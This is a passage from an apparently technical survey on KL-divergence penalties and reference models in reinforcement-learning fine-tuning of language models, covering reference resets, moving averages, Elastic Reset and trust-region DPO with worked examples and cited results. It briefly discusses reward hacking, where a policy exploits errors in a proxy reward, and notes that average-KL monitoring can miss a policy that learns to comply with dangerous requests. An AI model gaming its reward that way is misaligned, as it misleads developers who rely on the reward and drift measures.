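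The forward penalty preserved almost all of the model's mathematical ability, but Li and colleagues changed more than the direction of the KL in this comparison. They applied the forward penalty only to prompts that the starting model already answered correctly in at least six of eight attempts, and applied no penalty to the others. Like InstructGPT's pretraining mix, the method raises the probability of existing text.

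The results also depend on the starting model. When Li and colleagues trained the same Llama model on mathematics, average pass@k fell from 55.06 to 51.80 without a penalty and to 49.64 with the standard one. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a stronger model for the task, it rose from 65.39 to 67.71 without a penalty and to 68.01 with the standard one. In *UpSkill* (2026), which used a small arithmetic task, penalties of 0.05 to 0.10 prevented the collapse of variety and improved accuracy over several attempts, more so when the starting model had trained longer. This agrees with the condition Wang and colleagues derived.

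Pass@k mixes accuracy with variety, because a model that answers correctly more often scores higher even if all its answers are the same. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) measure variety separately, as the rate at which two correct responses to the same prompt use different solutions. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty reduced this rate for Qwen2.5-3B in 14 of 15 comparisons across three algorithms and five kinds of problem.

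They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with six penalty strengths (β), using the starting model as the reference. One task was to choose ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits. The starting model's correct answers differed 91 percent of the time. After training without a penalty, this fell to zero. With β = 0.3, it was 93 percent, and pass@8 was 0.825. On algebra problems, where different sequences of steps count as different solutions, the same β gave only 10 percent and a pass@8 of 0.207.

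An alternative method stored one example of each correct solution the policy found and trained on these examples repeatedly. It reached 0.816 on the algebra problems, but with even less variety (4 percent). On the snack task, it scored slightly below the KL penalty and kept much less variety. d'Aliberti and colleagues conclude that a reference can preserve only the variety it already has, and that storing examples is limited to solutions the policy discovers.

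Removing the KL penalty does not always reduce pass@k by much. On the mathematics benchmark AMC23, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that pass@32 fell from 0.875 to 0.767 under a variant of GRPO, but only to 0.850 under MaxRL, which gives correct responses more weight when they are rare. The MaxRL figure comes from a single run.

The length of training matters too. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the starting model failed to solve in 256 attempts. The model could solve some of them by the second pass over the training data, but it had lost part of these gains by the twentieth. It also stopped solving some problems that it could solve at the start, so total pass@256 could fall even though the model had learned to solve new ones.

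A policy can lose much of its variety even when its drift from the starting model is small. If the starting model spreads its probability evenly over 16 correct answers and the policy keeps only one, the drift is 2.8 nats. That is less than the 4.6 nats needed to raise a success rate from 1 percent to 100 percent without losing any correct answer.

### Rare prompts

Drift is averaged over prompts as well as responses, so a serious change on a rare kind of prompt hardly affects it. Suppose one training prompt in 10,000 asks for dangerous help, and the starting model complies one time in 1,000. If the trained policy always complies, KL on that prompt is at least 6.9 nats, but average drift may rise by only 0.0007 nats. *Retaining by Doing* uses 100 prompts to estimate KL, and a random sample of that size has about a 1 percent chance of containing such a request.

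If the training data contains no such prompts, neither the measured drift nor the penalty includes changes in the model's behavior on them. A stronger penalty on the training prompts might help indirectly by keeping the whole network closer to its starting point, but Li and colleagues' mathematics results show that this can fail. Developers therefore have to test the model on the missing prompts separately.

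## What happens in theory when the reference follows the policy

A KL penalty with the starting model as its reference pulls the policy towards that model throughout training, even if it protects some abilities much better than others. If the developer periodically replaces the reference with the current policy, the pull towards the starting model disappears. The formula for the optimum then gives how far the policy can move.

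### Repeated resets

Suppose training proceeds in rounds. Within a round the reference stays fixed and the policy reaches its optimum, and the developer then makes that policy the reference for the next round. The first round uses the starting model π₀, so it ends at

π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β)

where ∝ leaves out the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the second round, π₁ takes the place of π₀:

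π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ · exp(2r/β)

Every further round multiplies by the same factor, so after i rounds

π_i ∝ π₀ · exp(i · r/β)

This is also the optimum for a reference fixed at π₀ with penalty strength β/i. Here i is the number of rounds, so three rounds involve two resets. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* derives the same result but labels the starting model π¹, so the number of rounds in its formula, taken literally, is one too high.

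Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the starting model assigns each a probability of 0.5. The better answer has a reward of 1, the other has a reward of 0, and β is 0.5. Each round multiplies the odds of the better answer by e², or about 7.4.

| Round | Probability of the better answer | KL from the round's reference (nats) | Drift (nats) | Equivalent β with a fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
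| 1 | 0.881 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.073 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.011 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The KL divergence in the penalty shrinks towards zero while drift keeps rising. Adding up the three KL values doesn't recover the drift either, since they come to only 0.41 nats. For ideal rounds the difference has an exact form. With J_i for the expected reward after round i,

KL(π_i ‖ π₀) = KL(π_i ‖ π_{i−1}) + KL(π_{i−1} ‖ π₀) + ((i − 1)/β) · (J_i − J_{i−1})

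The last term is positive from the second round on as long as the reward is still rising, so drift is larger than the sum of the KL values from the separate rounds.

The same arithmetic shows why resets are appealing. Suppose the better answer starts with a probability of 0.001. With a fixed reference and β = 0.5, its optimal probability is only 0.007. With resets, it rises to 0.05 after two rounds, 0.29 after three and 0.75 after four, even though β stays at 0.5.

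As the rounds continue, the policy approaches the same endpoint as with a fixed reference and β going to zero, which is the starting model restricted to its highest-reward responses. In the two-answer example, drift at that endpoint is 0.69 nats. With a right-or-wrong reward, all correct answers remain because their rewards are tied, but scores from a reward model are rarely tied. If two good responses score 0.9 and 0.8, one round at β = 0.5 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one by 1.2, and 20 rounds multiply them by 55. Enough resets turn a small and possibly meaningless difference in score into a near-exclusive preference for one response.

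All this assumes that each round reaches its optimum. In practice, rounds stop earlier, and the result can depend on the path training takes. This is why, when researchers tested the equivalence, it held roughly for the proxy reward but not for the gold reward.

### The moving average as a slow reset

A moving-average reference takes in a share μ of the policy at each update instead of jumping to it. The effect is easy to derive if the average is over log-probabilities:

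log π_ref ← (1 − μ) · log π_ref + μ · log π + constant

Suppose again that the policy reaches its optimum before every update. Its log-probabilities then differ from the reference's by r/β, up to a constant for each prompt. An update moves the reference by a share μ of that gap, so it adds μr/β. After t updates the reference has accumulated μt · r/β, and the policy is one more r/β ahead:

π ∝ π₀ · exp((1 + μt) · r/β)

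At μ = 0.01, 100 updates have the same effect as one reset. In the two-answer example, the probability of the better answer reaches 0.982 after 100 updates and 0.998 after 200. A smaller μ slows the drift but doesn't stop it before the policy reaches the maximum reward.

The assumption that the policy reaches its optimum before every update is harder to defend for a moving average than for resets, because a moving average often updates after every training step. If the policy covers only 1 percent of the remaining gap to its optimum between updates, again with μ = 0.01, then after an initial phase the exponent grows about half as fast as it would under that assumption, but still without limit.

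This account is also an idealization because a moving-average reference averages weights, not log-probabilities. A network computes its next-token probabilities from scores called logits. If the logits were linear in the trained weights, averaging the weights would also average each token's log-probabilities, up to normalization. This holds when training changes only a final layer on top of frozen features. It doesn't hold when the whole network is trained, and the average can then also lag or oscillate in ways the formula leaves out.

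In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove that weighting the log-probabilities of the reference by 1 − λ and those of an optimally trained policy by λ gives the optimum for KL strength β/λ. Setting λ to 2 therefore imitates a second round without any training. They mix the two models' logits token by token, which only approximates the formula for whole responses. They report that the result behaves much like a model retrained at the corresponding strength. Mixing the models' weights instead also worked, but performed worse.

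At λ = 10, a 7-billion-parameter chat model began to run words together. This is only weak evidence of what would happen after ten actual rounds of training. Mixing at λ = 10 also multiplies any errors in the one trained model, while real rounds would test the policy on fresh responses.

### Mirror descent and policy iteration

The reset procedure is a form of mirror descent. To maximize a function, mirror descent replaces it with its linear approximation at the current point, subtracts a penalty for distance from that point, moves to the point that maximizes the result, and repeats. If the variables are the policy's probabilities and the distance is the KL divergence, one step of mirror descent is one round of training with the current policy as the reference, and the step size is 1/β. The linear approximation is exact because expected reward is linear in the probabilities.

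Exact mirror descent never lowers the probability of the best response to a prompt, because each round multiplies that response's probability by the largest factor. Ordinary policy-gradient training can lower it. Huang and colleagues construct a single-prompt problem in which the base model gives the best response with probability at least 1/6. Training with REINFORCE drives that probability close to zero before it recovers, even though expected reward rises at every step. They call this coverage collapse. It can happen because each step changes a response's logit by its probability times its advantage over the average reward, so a common response with a decent reward can gain faster than a rarer one with the best reward.

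In this example, the number of steps needed to come within ε of the maximum reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. If the penalty is weak enough to allow a nearly optimal policy, it has little effect until the probability of the best response is close to zero. On a modified version of the problem, Huang and colleagues reset the reference every 100 gradient steps. The probability of the best response then kept rising, and training converged faster.

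The problem is a worst case built for the proof, with exact gradients and no parameters shared between responses, so it doesn't show how often coverage collapses in practice. The "best" response is also just the one with the highest training reward, so if that reward is wrong, resets help the policy find the wrong response efficiently.

A round also needs more than one gradient step. Right after a reset, the policy and the reference are identical, so the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero. If the developer resets the reference after every gradient step, then on average the penalty has no effect on the update.

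Some training methods use a recent reference without an explicit KL penalty. At the optimum of each round, β · log(π/π_ref) equals the reward minus a constant for each prompt, and an algorithm can fit the policy to this equation by least squares. Huang and colleagues show that the methods used to train the Kimi language models do this and also approximate mirror descent.

The previous policy has been a common reference for longer outside language modeling. Regularized policy iteration alternates between estimating the value of each action under the current policy and improving the policy within a KL limit around the previous one. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) applies this method to simulated robots. The algorithm samples actions from the previous policy, weights each by exp(Q/η), where Q is the action's estimated value, and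 trains the policy network to imitate the weighted sample. It adjusts η, which plays the role of β, to match a KL limit set in advance for each round.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues warn that limiting the KL divergence from the previous policy only postpones premature convergence. The policy loses a little entropy in each round and can settle on the best action it has seen, even if a better one exists. They solved this for Gaussian policies by limiting changes to the mean and the spread separately, but a distribution over tokens doesn't have a separate mean and spread to limit.

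Kitamura, Zhu and Matsubara (2021), in *Geometric Value Iteration*, describe the same endpoint in general terms. The penalty vanishes once the policy stops changing, so it no longer keeps the policy random, and the final policy is deterministic. They also note that penalizing divergence from the previous policy amounts to acting on an average of all past value estimates. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) estimates this average directly. For linear value functions, it can do this by averaging weights, but the paper discusses this shortcut's limitations in practice.

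For a language model whose reward changes from round to round, the counterpart of that average is a sum:

π_i ∝ π₀ · exp((r₁ + r₂ + … + r_i)/β)

Summing rewards across rounds helps if each round's reward has its own independent error, because the errors partly cancel. Over 25 rounds, the true part of the sum grows 25-fold, while the typical size of the accumulated error grows only fivefold. But a frozen reward model repeats the same error in every round, so that error also grows 25-fold.

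### When the reference inherits a fault

If the proxy reward in the two-answer example instead gives 1 to the wrong answer and 0 to the right one, every number in the table stays the same, but the probabilities are now those of the wrong answer. The right answer's probability falls to 0.119, then 0.018, then 0.002. The KL divergence from the current reference shrinks just as it did before, so monitoring it would not reveal the error.

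With a fixed reference and β = 0.5, the right answer's probability would have fallen only to 0.119. With a fixed reference and a weaker penalty, β = 0.17, it would have fallen to the same 0.002, so a bad reward can do equal damage whether the reference is fixed or updated. The two arrangements differ once someone corrects the reward. With π₀ as the reference and β = 0.5, the optimum under the corrected reward gives the right answer a probability of 0.881. With π₃ as the reference, it gives only 0.018, and the policy needs three rounds with the corrected reward to return to its original even odds. Returning in a single round would raise expected reward by about 0.50 but incur a penalty of 1.15.

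The penalty now preserves the fault, just as it does when the reference is an earlier RL checkpoint trained on a flawed reward. It also preserves changes that don't affect the reward. If training happens to make one of two equally good solutions rare, a penalty towards the starting model pushes their ratio back to its original value, whereas after a reset the penalty maintains the lopsided ratio.

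The closest experimental evidence concerns the policy each round starts from, which is a separate choice from the reference. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds of collecting feedback, retraining the reward model and optimizing the policy. Overoptimization tended to decrease over the rounds as the reward models improved. Restarting each round from the base policy was robust but limited how far optimization could go, while policies started from other points often failed to recover from early overoptimization. These results fit the calculation above but don't isolate the effect of the reference, since a policy that starts from a faulty policy may fail to recover even without a penalty.

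### A recent and a distant reference

One remedy is to keep two penalties, one towards a recent copy of the policy to limit the step and one towards an older model to limit the total distance. For references π_A and π_B with strengths β_A and β_B, training maximizes

E[r] − β_A · KL(π ‖ π_A) − β_B · KL(π ‖ π_B)

Let β = β_A + β_B be the total strength and w = β_B/β the share that belongs to π_B. Writing out both KL divergences, the total penalty is

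β · E[log π − (1 − w) · log π_A − w · log π_B]

The last two terms together are the logarithm of π_A^(1−w) · π_B^w, the geometric mixture of the two references. Apart from a constant, the double penalty is therefore an ordinary KL penalty towards that mixture, and the optimum follows as before:

π* ∝ π_A^(1−w) · π_B^w · exp(r/β)

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves this for any number of references. An earlier proposal optimized a lower bound on the objective instead, which leads to a harmonic mean of the references.

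A geometric mixture favors responses that are reasonably likely under both models. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.5 under one reference and 0.000001 under the other, and the weights are equal. The geometric mean is 0.0007 before normalization, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary average and 0.000002 for the harmonic mean. A response that is very unlikely under the starting model is therefore still penalized heavily even after it becomes likely under the recent reference.

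Now let π_A be the policy from the previous round and π_B the starting model, and write a_i for the factor on the reward in the exponent after round i. The mixture keeps a share 1 − w of the previous factor, and the new round adds 1/β:

a_i = (1 − w) · a_{i−1} + 1/β

With w = 0 the factor grows without bound, as it did with resets alone. With any positive w it converges to 1/(wβ), which equals 1/β_B. So only the penalty towards the starting model determines where training ends, and the penalty towards the recent policy just affects how fast it gets there.

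In the two-answer example, with both penalties at strength 0.25, the probability of the better answer rises to 0.881, 0.953 and 0.971 in the first three rounds and levels off at 0.982. Drift never exceeds 0.60 nats. If the proxy reward is wrong for three rounds, the probability of the right answer falls to 0.029, but one round with the corrected reward brings it back to 0.56. With only the recent reference, it would be 0.018 after the same four rounds.

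The second penalty requires another forward pass over every response. It also brings back the original dilemma in a milder form, because a strong β_B again keeps the policy from learning answers that the starting model rarely gives. A developer could occasionally replace the distant reference, but that would remove the limit on total drift.

### SAGE-GRPO

In *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation*, Zheng, Kong and colleagues (2026) use a double penalty of this kind in their SAGE-GRPO method. One term penalizes distance from the previous step's policy, and the other penalizes distance from a copy of the policy that they refresh every N steps. They compare the first to controlling velocity and the second to controlling position. They argue that a reference fixed at the starting model leads to underfitting, and that penalizing only distance from the previous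 policy allows unbounded drift even if every step is small.

But neither of their references is the starting model. Between refreshes, the policy can approach the optimum for the older copy, which adds r/β_pos to the exponent, where β_pos is the strength of the position term, and after the refresh it can add the same amount again. In the ideal case, their double penalty therefore slows drift without limiting how far the policy can move, although they present it as a way to prevent long-term drift.

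They tested the method on HunyuanVideo 1.5, a text-to-video model. The reward came from VideoAlign, a model that scores visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt. The table gives the sum of the three scores after training with two weightings of the reward. HunyuanVideo 1.5 scored 0.065 before this training.

| Reward used in training | No KL penalty | Fixed reference | Double penalty |
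|---|---|---|---|
| Three scores weighted equally | 0.486 | 0.224 | 0.217 |
| Agreement with the prompt weighted double | −0.122 | 0.286 | 0.807 |

The double penalty did far better with one weighting, but with the other it did no better than a fixed reference, and training without any penalty did best. VideoAlign also supplied the training reward, so a high score may partly come from exploiting its errors. On PickScore, a separate model of human preference, the double penalty scored slightly higher than training without a penalty under both weightings (0.745 to 0.736 and 0.742 to 0.736).

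These results are weak evidence about language models. A video generator of this type produces its output by removing noise in many small steps, and the KL divergence in each step is a scaled squared difference between two predictions. Zheng and colleagues set the overall penalty strength between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, and those values have no direct counterpart for a distribution over tokens. Their controller also weakens the penalty when the KL divergence rises well above its target, whereas the usual rule strengthens it, so the permitted region changes size during the run as well as moving.

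## Elastic Reset, which returns the policy to an average of itself

Unlike resetting the reference to the current policy, which lowers the penalty without reducing drift, a policy reset reduces drift by moving the policy back while the reference stays fixed. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie et al., 2023) proposes resetting the policy to a moving average of its own weights instead of restarting it from scratch.

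### The algorithm

1. Make the policy and the moving average identical copies of the initial model.
2. Train the policy with PPO or REINFORCE. After each step, mix a share μ of the policy's weights into the average.
3. After a fixed number of steps, replace the policy's weights with those of the average.
4. Set the average back to the initial model and return to step 2.

With PPO, resets don't change the value network, which estimates the reward a partial response will eventually earn. A KL penalty is optional, but all three of the paper's main experiments include one. The average generates no text during training and can be stored in CPU memory, so a reset adds almost no overhead, whereas a KL penalty needs an extra forward pass.

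### One cycle in numbers

Suppose a policy makes two independent choices in each response. It picks either a better answer, with a reward of 1, or a worse one, with a reward of 0. It also picks one of two phrasings, which don't affect the reward. One parameter is the log-odds of the better answer, and another is the log-odds of the first phrasing. Both start at 0, so every option has a probability of 0.5.

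Training raises the answer parameter by 0.04 per update, while noise makes the phrasing parameter jump between 2 and −2. The run uses μ = 0.01 and a reset every 100 updates.

| Point in training | Log-odds of the better answer | Probability of the better answer | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Update 100, before the reset | 4.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Update 100, after the reset | 1.49 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
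| Update 163 | 4.01 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Update 200, before the reset | 5.49 | 0.996 | 0.99 |
| Update 200, after the reset | 2.43 | 0.92 | 0.41 |

The policy regains its earlier reward in 63 updates instead of 100 because the average preserved part of its progress. Drift falls partly because the average contains older weights, but an ordinary run could also reduce drift by stopping earlier. The reset's advantage over stopping early comes from the phrasing parameter, whose jumps cancel in the average. An ordinary run that stopped at a probability of 0.82 would have a drift of 0.54 nats, compared with 0.22 after the reset.

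Setting the average back to the initial model matters from the second cycle on. Without that step, the second reset would return the policy to log-odds of 2.98 instead of 2.43, and each later reset would return it to a value 1.49 higher than the last. With it, the log-odds after each reset level off at about 4.1. This limit exists only because the initial model still makes up 37 percent of the average at each reset. If the resets were much further apart, that share would shrink to nothing and the limit would disappear.

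### Language drift and seeded iterated learning

Before reinforcement learning from human feedback became common, researchers saw the same problem in pairs of models that had to cooperate through language. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes how such models slowly drift away from normal language when training rewards only the task. Grammar can erode, so "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". Words can change meaning, as when one model used "an old teaching" to mean an old man. A model can also agree to one trade and then carry out another.

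The proposed remedy, seeded iterated learning, alternates between training a teacher and a student. The teacher starts as a copy of the student and trains on the task for a while. It then labels a set of examples, and the student imitates those labels for a limited number of steps before the cycle repeats. The limit is meant to filter out the teacher's new quirks, which are harder to learn from a few examples than regular language is.

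Lu and colleagues tested seeded iterated learning on the translation game, a benchmark from *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019). One model translates French into English and another translates that English into German, but training supplies only French and German sentences. Before joint training, the final German scored 15.7 BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Ordinary training raised that score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2. Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and preserved the English. When they stopped the cycles partway through, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept rising, so the cycles had been preventing drift.

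*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), from the same group, found that models trained this way assigned lower likelihood to human-written text. Models trained with the main alternative, which mixes supervised examples into training, collapsed late in the run. Combining the two methods reduced both problems.

Elastic Reset still repeatedly returns the policy to an earlier state, but it replaces the long imitation phase with a weight average. It also draws on resets in deep reinforcement learning, where an agent can overfit to its first experiences and then learn poorly from later ones. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that periodic resets countered this across many tasks, even where dropout and penalties on large weights did not. On a task without the problem, the agent recovered from each reset within a few thousand steps.

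Those agents could relearn quickly from a buffer of past experience. PPO and REINFORCE normally discard old responses, so Noukhovitch and colleagues instead used the moving average and, with PPO, the value network to carry progress across a reset.

### Translation through English

The first test was the translation game, with a six-layer transformer for each direction. The English score on held-out sentences measured drift, so a drop in it directly showed lost ability. Each method ran for 50,000 updates with five random seeds. Elastic Reset used μ = 0.01, a reset every 23,000 steps and a very weak KL penalty of 0.001.

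| Method | German score (BLEU) | English score (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 23.8 | 36.2 |
| English translator frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| REINFORCE | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| REINFORCE with KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| REINFORCE with supervised translation | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset came within 0.3 points of the best German score with no net drop in its English score. After the first reset, the German score dipped slightly and recovered within 5,000 steps, while the English score jumped and stayed above its old level.

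Two of the baselines are weaker than you would expect from their names. The KL penalty, at β = 0.05, measured distance from a small model of English text that ignored the French sentence, so it could penalize odd English but not a fluent mistranslation. Seeded iterated learning performed far worse than in the 2020 paper. Noukhovitch and colleagues, including Strub and Courville, who also co-wrote that paper, could not reproduce its results despite months of work with the original team. They suspect a difference in the pretrained models.

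The timing of the final measurement also favored Elastic Reset, since the last reset came only 4,000 steps before the end. To avoid relying on a single measurement, Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted the best English score that each method reached at every level of German. Elastic Reset scored higher in English than the other methods at every German level it reached. The advantage was smaller with older recurrent networks, where REINFORCE lost 2.6 points of English and Elastic Reset lost none, while their German scores were nearly equal.

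### Positive film reviews

The second experiment trained the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 to complete IMDB film reviews as positively as possible. A small classifier supplied the reward, a sentiment score from 0 to 1. The drift measure was perplexity on real reviews, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting them.

The PPO baseline had a KL penalty towards the initial model, whose strength started at 0.1 and was adjusted by the algorithm during training. Another baseline, NLPO, restricts the policy to tokens that have high probability under a delayed copy of it. Elastic Reset ran on top of PPO with μ = 0.005, a KL strength of only 0.001 and a reset every 17 epochs during the 50 epochs of training.

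| Method | Sentiment (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 0.489 ± 0.01 | 32.45 ± 0.13 |
| PPO | 0.596 ± 0.02 | 33.45 ± 0.40 |
| NLPO | 0.558 ± 0.06 | 33.12 ± 0.74 |
| Elastic Reset | 0.611 ± 0.02 | 33.32 ± 0.23 |

The final scores of PPO and Elastic Reset are too close to separate with five seeds. The curve over the whole run is stronger evidence for Elastic Reset, which had lower perplexity than PPO at each level of sentiment.

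That advantage depends partly on the training budget. When Noukhovitch and colleagues varied PPO's KL strength from 0 to 1.0, stronger penalties gave a better tradeoff but slower learning. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that a penalty raises the proxy reward (here, sentiment) at a given amount of drift. A PPO run with a strong penalty and many more epochs might therefore close some of the gap. Elastic Reset depended much less on the penalty, and without one it roughly matched PPO's best tradeoff.

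### A technical chatbot

The largest experiment used LLaMA-7B, which Noukhovitch and colleagues first fine-tuned on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A reward model, trained to predict which of two answers had more upvotes, was correct 64 percent of the time. Training changed only a small set of added weights (LoRA), so the moving average and the resets applied only to those weights.

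PPO and Elastic Reset both used a KL penalty of 0.02 towards the initial model. Elastic Reset used μ = 0.005 and reset every 260 epochs during the 600 epochs of training. The researchers measured drift during training as KL from the initial model. After training, they also measured perplexity on StackExchange text and tested the models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

| Measure | Initial model | PPO | Elastic Reset |
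|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in reward | 0 | 0.81 ± 0.06 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Perplexity | 4.43 | 4.62 | 4.57 |
| HumanEval, one attempt (%) | 11.0 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| HumanEval, ten attempts (%) | 12.7 | 10.7 | 13.0 |

This is the most useful of the three results, because HumanEval tests an ability that the reward did not measure. PPO reduced the initial model's single-attempt score by more than a quarter, while Elastic Reset did not reduce it at all. On the plot of reward against KL, Elastic Reset was level with PPO or slightly worse at low reward, and clearly better at high reward. A developer who plans to stop early would therefore gain little from it.

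The error ranges come from scoring with three reward models, not from repeating the training. Those reward models differed only in their random seeds, so they probably share many mistakes. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the 3.2-point gap between the methods is about five problems.

### Separating the reset from the average

To find out which part of the method matters, Noukhovitch and colleagues compared it with two simpler versions on the film reviews, and the full method beat both. Of the simpler versions, returning the policy to the initial model worked better at high reward because it removed more drift, while returning it to an average that never restarts preserved more progress and so worked better at low reward. They also tracked an average of the policy during an ordinary PPO run without resetting to it. This average had a better tradeoff between reward and drift than the policy but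 gained reward far more slowly.

In the translation game, resetting the policy to the initial model scored 32.5 for German and 33.3 for English. Resetting it to an average that never restarts scored 32.9 and 36.3, and the full method scored 33.0 and 36.3. Restarting the average therefore gave no measurable benefit in this game.

The settings explain why. If the average updates after every training step at μ = 0.01, then after 23,000 steps it retains almost nothing of the initial model and trails the policy by only about 100 steps, so a reset can undo little of the policy's steady movement. Most of the recovered English would then have to come from canceling noise, as with the phrasing parameter in the example.

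On the film reviews, the average seems to have changed much more slowly than its stated μ of 0.005 implies. In a 100-epoch run, PPO reached nearly the maximum reward before its average improved even slightly. If the average had updated with each of the roughly 1,280 gradient updates in an epoch, it would have trailed the policy by less than a sixth of an epoch. One update per epoch would fit the result better. The initial model would then still make up 92 percent of the average at the first reset, so the method would be close to restarting from the initial model. The same μ can produce very different resets depending on how often the average updates, so anyone reusing a published value should check the update frequency.

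Noukhovitch and colleagues also suggest that the value network improves during training and so guides the policy more directly after each reset. In a supporting experiment, PPO with a trained value network reached the same reward as PPO with a frozen one, but with less drift. They did not run Elastic Reset with the value network reset as well, so they did not measure how much keeping it contributes.

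### How much the interval matters

The paper is inconsistent about how much the reset interval matters. It lists sensitivity to the interval as a limitation, and the researchers chose the interval by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting. But on the film reviews, intervals of 10, 17, 26 and 35 epochs gave nearly the same tradeoff between reward and perplexity.

Both can be true, because the interval can change how far a run has progressed at a given epoch without changing the tradeoff. However, the only sweep covers one small task, and the chatbot run had just two resets at a single interval. The overfitting heuristic also requires a measure of lost quality that the developer trusts. On the film reviews, the researchers found no improvement after the second reset.

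### Later uses and open questions

Published replications of Elastic Reset on newer language models are hard to find. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which Noukhovitch also co-authored, borrows the fixed schedule but resets the reference instead of the policy. Its main comparisons do not include Elastic Reset.

A close recent relative comes from preference training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, train several times on each batch of prompts and pull the policy back before each pass:

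θ ← α · θ + (1 − α) · θ₀

Here θ₀ is the initial model and α is the share of the current weights that the policy keeps. Every reset gives the initial model a definite share of the new weights, which a moving average does not guarantee. The method also makes the updated policy the new reference after each pass, so it resets both the policy and the reference.

The motivation is again early overfitting. When the researchers trained a Llama model 200 times on one small batch before training it on the rest of the data, its mathematics scores stayed below those of a normally trained model. They report gains in mathematical and general reasoning with several preference-training methods. But their method also changes the mix of training data and adds a supervised loss, so the gains can't be attributed to the reset alone.

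*When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) intervenes before reinforcement learning begins. It takes models that have had so much supervised training that they no longer improve much under reinforcement learning, merges their weights with those of the base model, and resets selected neurons. This is meant to restore the models' capacity to learn, whereas Elastic Reset is meant to preserve abilities during the run.

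The 2023 experiments don't show whether Elastic Reset reduces overoptimization, because in both language-model tasks the reward used for evaluation was the training reward or a close copy of it. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge this and say no open benchmark with a gold reward model existed at the time. Lower perplexity and a preserved programming score show that the model kept some abilities, but they don't measure whether people would prefer its answers.

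It's also unclear how well the method would work for reasoning models. GRPO has no value network, so with a fixed answer checker only the averaged policy would preserve progress across a reset. The translation game also used REINFORCE without a value network, but its German translator kept learning alongside the policy. A reasoning model may also need thousands of updates to find a rare solution method, and a reset that removes noise could remove that method too, a risk that none of the three tasks tests.

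## Trust-region DPO and moving references in preference training

Elastic Reset moves the policy back while the reference stays fixed. In 2024, researchers working on direct preference optimization (DPO) instead moved the reference towards the policy. DPO usually trains on stored responses, so a moving reference acts differently there than in reinforcement learning.

### Where the reference enters the DPO loss

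The optimum formula gives the best policy for a known reward. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

A policy's log-ratio to the reference therefore defines a reward, up to a constant for each prompt. DPO combines this with the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response y_w to response y_l with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constant cancels in the difference. Let m be log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x), the policy's log-odds for the preferred response, and let m_ref be the same quantity under the reference. The loss on a stored pair is then

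L = −log σ(β · (m − m_ref))

So the reference contributes one number per pair. With a fixed reference, a developer can compute these numbers before training and then remove the reference model from memory.

The loss depends only on the two stored responses and contains no KL divergence over the policy's own responses. m can rise even if both stored responses lose probability. If the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 10 nats and that of the rejected one by 50, m rises by 40 and the loss falls, while the freed probability goes to responses that nobody has compared.

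The gradient of the loss is −β · σ(−β(m − m_ref)) · ∇m. At β = 0.05, the σ factor is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.12 once m exceeds m_ref by 40 nats, and 0.007 at 100 nats. On a single labeled pair, the gradient updates that raise m therefore shrink as m grows, but they never reverse. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead describes a penalty that grows until it dominates the loss and blocks improvement.

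Moving the reference toward the current policy makes the DPO loss push up the policy's log-probability margin m between the preferred response y_w and the rejected one again. Suppose people prefer y_w three times out of four. The loss is lowest where m − m_ref = log(3)/β, or 22 nats at β = 0.05, where m_ref is the reference's margin. If the developer resets the reference to the policy at that point, the target for m rises by another 22 nats, and it does so again at every later reset, even though the data still show the same three-to-one preference. Repeated resets have the same effect in reinforcement learning, but here the effect comes from training on stored pairs.

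### TR-DPO and its two updates

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) proposed trust-region DPO (TR-DPO) in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. It has two versions. The soft update mixes a share μ of the policy's weights into the reference after every training step (the paper writes α for this share). The hard update, a reference reset, copies the policy into the reference every τ steps.

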